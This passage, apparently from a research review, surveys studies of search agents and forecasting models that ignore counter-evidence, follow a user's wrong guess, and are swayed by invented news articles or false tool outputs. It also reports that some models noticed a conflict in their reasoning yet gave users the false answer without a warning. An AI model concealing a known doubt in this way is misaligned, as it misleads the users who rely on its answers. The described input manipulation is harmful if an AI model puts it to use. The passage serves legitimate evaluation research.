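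Describing the earlier work as another assistant's instead of the agent's own made no detectable difference. Psychologists explain the sunk-cost effect in people partly by a sense of responsibility for past choices, but here the content of the record seems to matter rather than who produced it.

Agents can also fail by stopping too soon. In another test, the software rigged the first five searches to favour the dead end, so the agent did the unproductive work itself. Qwen3-Next searched again in only 25 of 200 runs, but found the right route in 24 of those. Claude Opus 5 nearly always kept searching and found the route in 85% of runs.

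### A user's wrong guess

In another set of worlds, the evidence is evenly split, but a careful reader can still find the answer. For example, an agent asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables can find three firsthand records from the period naming Dagny Vantiel and three later records naming Maren Corvane. In one condition, the user tentatively suggests Corvane and asks the agent to check.

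Three columns of the table show how many percentage points the user's wrong guess lowered each model's accuracy, how often the agent retrieved a document supporting the right answer, and how often it opened one. The last column shows how often the agent gave the wrong name after opening such a document, first without the user's guess and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Retrieved less often | Opened less often | Wrong name after opening |
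|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% / 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% / 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% / 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% / 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% / 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% / 18% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Missing responses again ruled out a reliable result for Fable 5.

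The two GPT models mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved it, but opened it in 39% of those runs, compared with 77% without the guess. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku opened it nearly as often as they did without the guess, but were more likely to give the wrong name afterwards.

Luna may have missed the evidence because of how it worded its queries. When given the guess, it included the suggested name in 79% of them, compared with 14% without the guess. In a keyword search, copying the name can bias the results even if the model has no preference for confirming the guess, so the experiment can't show whether Luna had such a preference.

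Rankers that go beyond matching keywords can have a similar problem. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) tested rankers on questions that contained a user's misconception, using a fixed retriever rather than an agent. A standard reranker needed ten passages to include the correcting evidence as often as a specially trained ranker did with five.

Telling Luna a correct guess raised its accuracy by 30.5 points, and telling it a wrong one lowered accuracy by 43.5 points. Based on these figures, telling Luna a guess improves its accuracy on average only if the guess is right more than about 59% of the time.

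### Telling an agent to seek counter-evidence

An earlier system, described in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (2025), looks for evidence both for and against a claim. It beat plain RAG on claims about climate change and autism when tested with GPT-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Its software controls the procedure, whereas a search agent has to decide how to carry out an instruction.

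Xiao and Yu tested two instructions on six models in cases where the user had made a wrong guess. The first was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. The second was to "open and read at least one source supporting each candidate answer you have seen". The table shows the change in percentage points compared with no added instruction.

| Model | Seek evidence against: opened counter-evidence | Seek evidence against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
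|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | -1.0 | -1.0 | -2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | -10.5 | +4.0 | -12.5 |

For every model that improved, the instruction to seek evidence against the current answer worked better than the instruction to read both sides. It recovered nearly all of Sol's lost accuracy. Telling an agent to read a source for each answer "you have seen" helps little if its search has found only one answer, which may explain why the instruction to read both sides had a smaller effect on the two GPT models.

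Getting an agent to open more counter-evidence is not enough to make it more accurate. Both instructions made MiniMax less accurate, even though it opened more documents that supported the right answer. GLM-5's accuracy, by contrast, rose by 30 points with almost no change in what it opened. The wrong guess had lowered its accuracy by only 21 points, so the instruction must have done more than cancel the effect of the guess.

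These results suggest that the remedy should depend on which step fails. An agent that never retrieves counter-evidence could search again without the user's guess in the query. If the agent doesn't open useful results, the software could put their text directly into the context. An agent that reads the evidence but dismisses it needs help weighing it, perhaps by comparing firsthand records with later ones.

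This is still a hypothesis, and the results fit it only partly. Qwen3-Next mainly failed to open documents, yet the instruction to open them barely helped. GLM-5 and MiniMax both tended to dismiss evidence they had opened, but the same instructions helped one and harmed the other. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory. They also tested the instructions only with wrong guesses, so they did not measure any harm the instructions might do when the user is right.

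### Testing a guess by trying to break it

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied whether models try to disprove their own ideas. They adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule. On each of 45 turns, it guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers and learns whether they obey it.

Suppose the model sees 79, 43, 31 and guesses that all three numbers must be prime. The hidden rule is that no number may be larger than the one before it. If the model tests 89, 67, 2, the answer is yes, but the model can't tell which rule is right because the numbers fit both. If it tests 8, 6, 4, the answer is also yes, which proves the guess wrong because none of these numbers is prime.

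The researchers calculated the ratio of tests that did not fit the model's current guess to tests that did. The ratio was below 1 in all 11 setups, which combined eight models with different reasoning modes, so models mostly tested numbers that fitted their guess. Models tended to find the rule more often in setups with higher ratios.

A low ratio is not always a sign of poor reasoning. If the model guesses "no number is larger than the one before" and the true rule also requires primes, testing 8, 6, 4 fits the guess but exposes the error, because the true rule rejects it. The hidden rules in this game were generally broad, though, which makes tests that don't fit the guess more useful. The ratio also doesn't explain all the differences in success. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering raised its success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

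Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In one, they told the model to pick a property of its last test and try numbers with the opposite property. In the other, they asked it to find two rules, one for numbers that fit and one for numbers that don't.

In the six setups where models reasoned at length, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the two prompts. In the five setups without such reasoning, it rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt but fell to 13% with the two-rules prompt. A run counted as a success if any guess along the way was right, so these figures don't measure whether the model could identify the right answer once it had guessed it.

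To make the habit permanent, the researchers recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed under the opposites prompt, then trained models to propose similar tests without that prompt. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a 32-billion-parameter model's tests almost tripled its success rate. Models trained on their own prompted tests also improved on a different puzzle, in which they had to work out which objects switch on a machine, but they gained less from the training than from the prompt itself.

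Some of the benefit carried over to mathematics. When told that an answer was wrong and given up to five retries, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% of problems from a 2025 competition, up from 33% before training. The larger model's gains were small enough that they could be due to chance. In the games, the model was told whether each test obeyed the rule or switched on the machine, and in mathematics, whether its answer was right. A web search doesn't provide such reliable feedback, and the researchers didn't test the training remedy on agents that gather documents.

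### Pages that agents retrieve but don't read

Agents often answer from the short excerpts on the results page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested agents on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna searched for PayPal's chief executive, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed a name that was five months out of date.

With its own web search, Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched. When the researchers gave seven model setups the same fixed results, the share ranged from 2.6% to 76%. Answers based only on excerpts were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened.

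That comparison doesn't prove that reading prevented the errors, because models may read more on some kinds of question than on others. A further test on 50 sports claims provides better evidence. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the relevant page among the results, and none when the page was already in its prompt. With the page in its prompt, Qwen3 8B still accepted 8 of 49, down from 16.

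Walters and colleagues also had the software repeat the full prompt each time an agent opened a page. This corrected 41 of 157 failed checks in which the agent had to find one outdated line among true ones.

### Correcting an earlier answer

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) recorded a model's own wrong answer to a hard question, put it back into the conversation as an earlier guess and let the agent search. On 100 questions, the earlier guess raised the share of runs that ended with that wrong answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron 3 Nano.

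The two agents missed the correction at different steps. None of the 21 Nemotron runs that repeated the guess had retrieved the page with the right answer. Of the ten Qwen3.5 runs that repeated the guess, eight had retrieved the page, but only three had opened it.

When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-containing pages that the agents retrieved rose by 8.6 percentage points. Their accuracy rose by only an estimated 0.5 points, with a margin of error of more than five points either way.

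In a smaller test with about 25 questions per agent, the researchers put the right page at the top of the first results. The agents opened a source with the decisive passage in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting that passage directly into the context, rather than a neutral one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron.

Nemotron gained less because in 19 of 51 runs it already had the decisive passage but kept searching until it reached its limit, then returned no answer. An agent told to keep looking for counter-evidence therefore also needs a rule for when to stop.

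Pagadala and colleagues also tested whether models would overrule evidence in supplied passages, with no search involved. Nemotron answered 73.2% of questions correctly with no earlier answer in the conversation, 57.2% after its own confident wrong answer, and 40.3% when the user insisted on that answer. The confident wrong answer lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points for Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b.

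When the user insisted on a claim, gpt-oss scored 12.6 points lower, but it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. The user had asked it to confirm the claim, so some of these refusals may have been a way of not confirming it.

### Evidence that doesn't change the conclusion

Agents that run experiments can also gather a result and then ignore it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in eight scientific fields. In 68% of the runs analysed, the agent ignored at least one result it had obtained. Agents revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of runs.

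Some of that unused evidence was unimportant. The rate was 82% on routine procedures, which may produce many results that need no response, and 60% on problems that required testing hypotheses. A language model labelled the steps, so the percentages depend on its judgment.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests agents by changing the data rather than interpreting their reasoning. When the researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Reversing the evidence often didn't change the answer either. An agent can reasonably distrust data that contradict known biology, but in most runs where the agent kept the expected answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

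One possible remedy is to make agents record each change in belief. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only planned their work never explicitly revised a belief, while agents under a protocol that required them to link each change to specific evidence made revisions in both directions. Such records make it easier to find where an agent dismissed a result, though a recorded revision may still be wrong.

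### True evidence for a different question

In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question. For example, an agent asked which film officially won Best Picture might find a page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. A fact-check would not remove this page, because it is accurate.

The researchers tested three agents on four sets of 100 questions. The added documents lowered accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell most for Tongyi DeepResearch, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the xbench set. On the xbench questions it had answered correctly before, it gave the neighbouring answer 20.7% of the time.

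Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points on the same set. Excerpts from the added documents appeared in all 100 runs the researchers examined for each agent, but Tongyi opened at least one of those documents in 74 runs and Gemini in two. Not opening a misleading page can therefore protect an agent, so the number of pages opened is a poor measure of careful research.

The same documents can help an agent that uses them as clues. On another set of questions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3% after the researchers added the documents, and the model rarely gave the neighbouring answer.

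Repeating one neighbouring answer lowered accuracy more than adding several different ones. Tongyi answered 49.5% of questions correctly with ten documents about a single neighbouring question, compared with 73.0% when the ten documents were spread over several neighbouring questions.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and state what each piece of evidence supported. The share of neighbouring answers fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%. In most cases where the model avoided a neighbouring answer, it apparently gave another wrong answer or none.

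### Tools that return a wrong answer

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with altered output from three tools: search, a calculator, and another model that reads documents for the agent. On average, the models repeated plausible false search results in 68.0% of cases, false claims in the other model's summary in 40.1%, and small calculation errors in 35.5%.

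For search questions that the models could answer correctly without tools, the rate was still 56.4%. Without tools, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after a search. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, abandoned correct answers in 33% to 40% of cases on a smaller set of questions. The researchers used the same false answer for every search on a question, so searching again was unlikely to expose it.

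An agent has even less to check when it receives only another model's summary, because it can't see what that model left out or changed. When agents used such summaries to answer questions about long documents, they repeated the summaries' false claims 94.7% of the time.

Some agents recognized the problem but did not warn the user. When two Qwen3 reasoning models repeated a false calculation, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and often included the correct number. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of answers that repeated false content contained a warning.

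Prompts modestly reduced how often agents used false search results. In six models, telling the agent to compare search results with its own knowledge lowered the rate from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling the agent to check conflicts with further tool calls lowered the rate only to 70.0%, but did not lower accuracy with correct results. Labeling the search results as unreliable also lowered the rate to about 70%.

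Training produced little improvement. The best result came from training Qwen3-30B on pairs of responses to the same false search result, so that it would prefer the response that did not rely on it. This lowered the model's use of false results by 4.7 points, but also lowered its accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points.

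## Forecasts scored against real outcomes, and base-rate prompts

Forecasting questions let researchers score whether retrieved articles make a model's answer better or worse. For example, they can ask a model how likely a city council is to pass a rent cap by June, with and without a set of news articles, then see which forecast came closer to what happened. Researchers can't use stance scores this way, because questions such as whether rent control works often have no agreed answer.

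### The Brier score

Most forecasting studies use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, o<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

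In the earlier example, a model raises its forecast of a rate cut from 60% to 85% after reading five bullish articles. If the central bank cuts rates, the score improves from (0.60 - 1)² = 0.16 to (0.85 - 1)² = 0.02. If the bank leaves rates alone, the score worsens from 0.36 to 0.72. One decision can't show whether the model was right to raise its forecast, so researchers average over many questions. Over many cases like this one, raising the forecast would improve the average score only if cuts followed more than 72.5% of the time, because 72.5% is halfway between the two forecasts and the forecast closer to the true frequency scores better on average.

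Counting correct predictions would miss a shift from 60% to 85%, because both count as "yes". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event that has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster says 60% and another says 100%. Both predict "yes" and are right 60% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

### What search does for current forecasters

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket, at several dates before each event ended. All 12 scored better when they could search dated news, read articles and run code than when they had no tools. With tools, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.650 to 0.554, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.805 to 0.655. These numbers are high because most events had more than two possible outcomes, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Spreading the probability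 evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.771, and the market's own prices scored 0.498.

Forecasts improved most when a lot of new evidence had appeared since the previous date. However, Ye and colleagues kept only events for which their archive held enough evidence for an informed forecast, which favours the tools. They also didn't measure whether the articles were one-sided.

The best AI forecasters are now about level with expert humans. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark.

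### Several articles that support one answer

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested much weaker forecasters, the small open models Qwen2.5 7B and Hermes 3 8B, on 500 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. They ran Qwen with two prompts. For each question, the model wrote search queries, and the software retrieved articles from a collection of 17.4 million. The model rated the articles for relevance and summarized the best ones. It then made five forecasts, and the software took the median.

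To test the effect of one-sided news, the researchers had a language model invent up to ten articles per question, all supporting the same answer, and added them to the collection. As a control, they added five invented articles that gave both answers equal weight. The table shows the Brier scores.

| Forecaster | No news | Real news | Five balanced articles added | Five "yes" articles added | Five articles against the original forecast added |
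|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard prompt | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 0.451 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base-rate prompt | – | 0.184 | 0.227 | 0.432 | 0.372 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.252 | 0.367 | – |

Real news alone made forecasts worse for Hermes and for Qwen with the standard prompt. Only 15% of the events happened, so a forecaster who said 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than anything in the table. Reading news raised the models' average forecast from 20% with no articles to 46% with three to five. Yet the news did contain useful information, because both models became slightly better at telling which events were more likely. They seem to have treated coverage of a possibility as evidence that it would happen.

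This is closer to ordinary one-sided context than the invented articles are. Lu and Zhang mention forecasts that went badly wrong because real coverage pointed to the wrong outcome, such as a report of an apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump. The results may differ from those in *Forecast-Dojo* because the models that gained from search there were newer and much larger, but the two studies also used different questions and tools.

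With the standard prompt, five invented "yes" articles raised Qwen's forecasts by 21.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the five balanced ones. A single "yes" article raised them by 13 points, about half the 27-point increase from ten. The cryptocurrency company Tether did not become insolvent in 2025, but Qwen gave that outcome a 95% probability after five invented reports of financial trouble, compared with 15% with real news.

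The larger shift with ten invented articles than with one isn't clear evidence of double counting, because a reader who took the articles for independent reporting should give ten of them more weight than one. Adding articles also crowded out the real news, and the shift reached 39 points when invented articles made up at least three-quarters of what the model kept. The experiment didn't test ten articles labelled as copies of one report, which would separate the effect of repetition from that of apparent agreement.

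The shift was the same whether the publisher was labeled as a major news agency or an obscure site. In the experiments on named sources, by contrast, names often changed which text a model preferred. Here the model forecast from bullet-point summaries, which may have dropped the name.

When the researchers added five articles supporting "no", Qwen's Brier score with the standard prompt improved from 0.250 to 0.217. These articles were as fictional as the others, but they pushed the forecasts toward "no", which was usually the correct answer. A better score alone therefore doesn't show that a model weighed its evidence well.

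### An average that hides the harm

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found the same problem with newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They placed one invented article in the context. Among forecasts that had originally opposed the article, it reversed 82% on stock questions and 74% on prediction-market questions. Rerunning the stock forecasts with no article reversed 17%.

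On the stock questions, the models predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it. These averages hide a harm that appears when the results are split by whether the article pointed the right way.

| Direction of the invented article | Right without the article | Right with the article |
|---|---|---|
| Turned out wrong | 50% | 15% |
| Turned out right | 46% | 86% |

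The researchers chose each article's slant without knowing the outcome, so the articles were right about half the time, and the gains from the right ones cancelled out the losses from the wrong ones. The forecasts did little more than repeat the outcome each article favored. Any test that scores forecasts based on slanted news needs to separate the cases where the article was right from those where it was wrong, because otherwise a model that follows whatever it reads can look unaffected.

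On stock questions, an invented article changed 64% of decisions, while a genuine article in the same position changed 22%. The invented articles reported events chosen to bear on the exact question, and the genuine ones were other news from the same weeks, so the gap doesn't show that invented articles are inherently more persuasive.

Zhang and Stadie found that supplying both sides didn't make models cautious. On 41 stock questions, they gave the models two invented articles with opposite implications. The share of forecasts predicting a move too small for an investor to act on fell from 68% with neither article to 31% with both. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations but still mostly chose a direction, so an answer can describe both sides while its numerical forecast reflects only one.

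### Real news that helps on some subjects and hurts on others

All of those added articles were fictional. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) used only real news. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 150 yes-or-no questions from the first seven months of 2025, both without news and with up to ten snippets per question, all published before the question opened. The table shows the share of correct answers.

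| Subject (25 questions each) | Four models, no news | Four models, with news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |

Average accuracy across all subjects barely changed, from 64% to 62%. News improved accuracy in finance and sports but lowered it in technology and entertainment. GPT-5 didn't lose accuracy on any subject, and its total rose from 94 correct answers to 99. But a single question changes GPT-5's score on a subject by four percentage points, so most of its changes could easily be chance.

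The study also reports Brier scores, but some of them can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its reported Brier score was 0.40. If the probability agrees with the answer, a correct answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1, so the highest possible score is 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The likely cause is the prompt, which asked for an answer and a "confidence" without saying whether confidence meant the chance of "yes" or the chance of being right. In the published examples, one "no" has a confidence of 0.34 and another has 0.85. If the researchers read the second as an 85% chance of "yes", they heavily penalized a good forecast. This problem doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

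Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news turned a right answer into a wrong one:

- **Recency.** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13, a model said no, because few trading days remained and the index was struggling to pass 6,000. After reading snippets about record highs, it said yes.
- **Rumour.** Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model first said no, citing precedent. It switched to yes after reading headlines that such an increase was likely, although the question required the tariffs to be in force by the deadline.
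- **Shifting definitions.** Asked whether applications for MATS would open in March, a model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme. The search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about that instead.

The researchers chose these cases as illustrations and didn't count how often each type occurred. In the first two, the articles could all be accurate and still mislead. News reports mostly cover what might change, but a forecaster also needs to know how often such changes happen on time.

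### How base-rate prompting works

A base-rate prompt asks the model how often an event happened in similar past cases before it considers the details of the current one. The model chooses that group of cases, called a reference class, states the frequency, and then adjusts it for what is different about the current case. This is meant to prevent base-rate neglect by giving the model a starting point that doesn't depend on the latest articles.

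Suppose the question is whether a state legislature will pass a bill to cap rents. Over the past decade, members introduced 1,000 bills, of which 125 cleared a committee and 50 became law. The rent bill has already cleared a committee. The starting point is 5% (50 out of 1,000) if the reference class is all bills, but 40% (50 out of 125) if it is only bills that cleared a committee.

The model then reads that the governor supports the bill. If governors are three times as likely to support a bill that passes as one that fails, this news triples the odds of passage. A 5% forecast rises to 14%, and a 40% forecast rises to 67%. If the bill fails, the new forecasts score 0.02 and 0.44, and if it passes, they score 0.75 and 0.11.

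The two forecasts differ because the first leaves out the committee vote. All 50 successful bills cleared a committee, compared with 75 of the 950 that failed, so clearing one multiplies the odds of success by about 12.7. Applying that adjustment to the first forecast raises it to 67%, the same as the second. The choice of reference class matters less if the model then accounts for everything that sets this case apart from the class. A forecast that starts from 40% already includes the committee vote, so counting the vote again would wrongly push it to 96%.

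When the news is one-sided, the difficult step is adjusting from the base rate. A base-rate prompt gives the model a starting point but no guidance on how far five supportive articles should move the forecast, so double counting can still push it far too high.

### Small gains from asking for the base rate

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt, the control, was a plain request for a probability. The base-rate prompt added the question "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and told the model to adjust from that frequency. A related prompt asked how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases.

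The table shows how each prompt changed the Brier score compared with the control. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 100 similar cases | -0.014 | -0.019* |
| Base rate first | -0.011 | -0.016* |
| Several reference classes | -0.004 | -0.009 |
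| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

The main analysis adjusts for differences in question difficulty and model ability. The simpler one treats the roughly 390 forecasts made with each prompt as independent, although four models answered the same 100 questions. The main analysis is therefore more trustworthy, and its result doesn't settle whether asking for the base rate helped at all. Even the larger estimate, an improvement of 0.016, is modest. For an event that doesn't happen, it is equivalent to forecasting 38% instead of 40%.

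Prompting models to reason in a Bayesian way made their forecasts clearly worse, even though Bayes' rule is the right way to combine a base rate with evidence. The forecasts were also bolder, averaging 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. The Brier score penalizes boldness that the forecaster's knowledge doesn't justify. But boldness can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt to reason step by step also produced bolder forecasts (17 points from 50%) without making them worse.

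In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and tried 18 longer prompts, some of which combined the best short ones. None produced a significant improvement after the same correction. Asking for the base rate and step-by-step reasoning together made no difference in the main analysis. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on textbook problems, telling models of the same era to think like a rational investor helped only modestly.

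The models in Schoenegger's studies received no documents, so the results show what a base-rate prompt adds to a model's own knowledge, but not whether it protects a model from a slanted set of articles. The prompt could help more with slanted articles, since there is more bias to correct, or the articles could outweigh the base rate the model started from.

### Base rates when the model also reads news

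In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) gave a search agent the actual base rate for questions about data series such as share prices. The base rate had a negligible effect because the agent could look up more specific data. For questions from prediction markets, giving the agent the current market price as an anchor improved its forecasts substantially. A market price is far more informative than a general frequency because it already reflects much of what traders know about the particular case.

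The same agent kept a running record of its probability estimate, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. On market questions, keeping this record improved Gemini 3.1 Pro's Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025, while GPT-5.4 showed no clear benefit. Writing down the evidence on both sides may have helped Gemini, but Murphy tested the record as a whole, so another part could explain the gain. The searches were not deliberately slanted.

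*The Corroboration Illusion* ran the closest test with slanted news, using a second Qwen prompt with instructions to "weigh base rates heavily", distrust reports from a single source, and remember that coverage of a possibility doesn't make it likely. With real news, this version scored 0.184, compared with 0.250 for the standard prompt. But five invented "yes" articles raised its forecasts more, by 22 points instead of 18 after subtracting the effect of balanced articles. Its average forecast started lower, at 39% instead of 49%, but both versions ended at around 70%.

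In the version with the base-rate prompt, Lu and Zhang also made the relevance filter stricter, so the model kept at most five articles instead of ten. The invented articles were highly relevant and passed the filter more often than real news. They made up about 74% of what the model read with the base-rate prompt, compared with 41% with the standard one. The larger shift could be entirely due to this more one-sided context, so it doesn't show that the prompt made the model more suggestible.

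A clean test would have a model forecast questions with known outcomes using the same slanted but accurate articles, with and without the base-rate instruction. No study published in 2026 appears to have done this.

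## Audits of deployed search assistants

Auditors put questions to a search assistant that people already use and study its answers. In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the documents, the tools or the prompt, whereas an audited assistant uses the company's real search index, model and instructions. The company discloses little about any of these, so if an answer leans one way, an auditor usually can't tell whether the search found only one side, the model left out the other side, or a hidden instruction made it follow the user's wording.

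*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the sources listed under an answer as a complete record of what the system retrieved. Results can also depend on how auditors access a product. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice, treats a chatbot's website and its developer interface as separate conditions because they may not run the same model. Results also date quickly because companies update these products often. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which covers five search products, notes that its results come from one moment and one location.

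Researchers can isolate causes if they control the software around the model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) does this by changing an agent's tools, instructions and memory, then recording what it does. Outsiders don't have that control over a commercial product.

### False claims in 2026 products

The newest audits mostly count false claims, which are easier to score than balance. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories spread by China, Russia, Iran or aligned sources since December 2025, and wrote one neutral and one leading question about each. One leading question, for example, was why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots,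 including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Mixed answers counted as failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to a magazine that had never published it, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

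NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search, counting a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories. Bing's mostly didn't, though they appeared for fewer than half of the queries.

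Google objected that many answers marked as failures gave useful context and links, and that the audit's questions are rare in normal use. The questions targeted known propaganda, so a failure rate of about a quarter doesn't imply that a quarter of everyday answers are false.

Trends over time are harder to interpret because chatbots now decline fewer questions. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the rate of false information in NewsGuard's audits rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a rate of more than 28%. But in 2024 most chatbots declined many questions about news and politics, and by 2025 they answered every one. A chatbot that declines a question can't repeat a falsehood, so this change may explain part of the rise.

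### Topics where mostly one side has published

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, asked 11 chatbots in English and Mandarin about ten false pro-China claims, five about Taiwan and five about the West. The table shows how often the chatbots repeated a claim when asked neutral and leading questions.

| Subject of the claim | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
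|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Lin and Blachez attribute the difference between languages to Chinese state content, which heavily influences Mandarin websites. They suggest that the Taiwan claims did worse because few international outlets report local Taiwanese news. One case supports the explanation about state content. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence when asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, but when asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

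However, the audit didn't count how many pages each side had published, and with five claims per subject, the Taiwan claims may have been harder to check. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. The results for individual chatbots are also imprecise. Meta AI's rates of 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin represent two and five answers out of 20.

Lin and Blachez also looked for stock phrases used by Chinese officials, such as the statement that Taiwan is "an inalienable part of China". These appeared in 7% of English answers and 18% of Mandarin ones. Many such phrases express a position, so a check for false claims would miss them.

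Mistral replied that it blacklists untrustworthy sites and works with public institutions to improve its coverage of other languages. Perplexity said its behaviour can vary between languages and that users should check answers against the cited sources.

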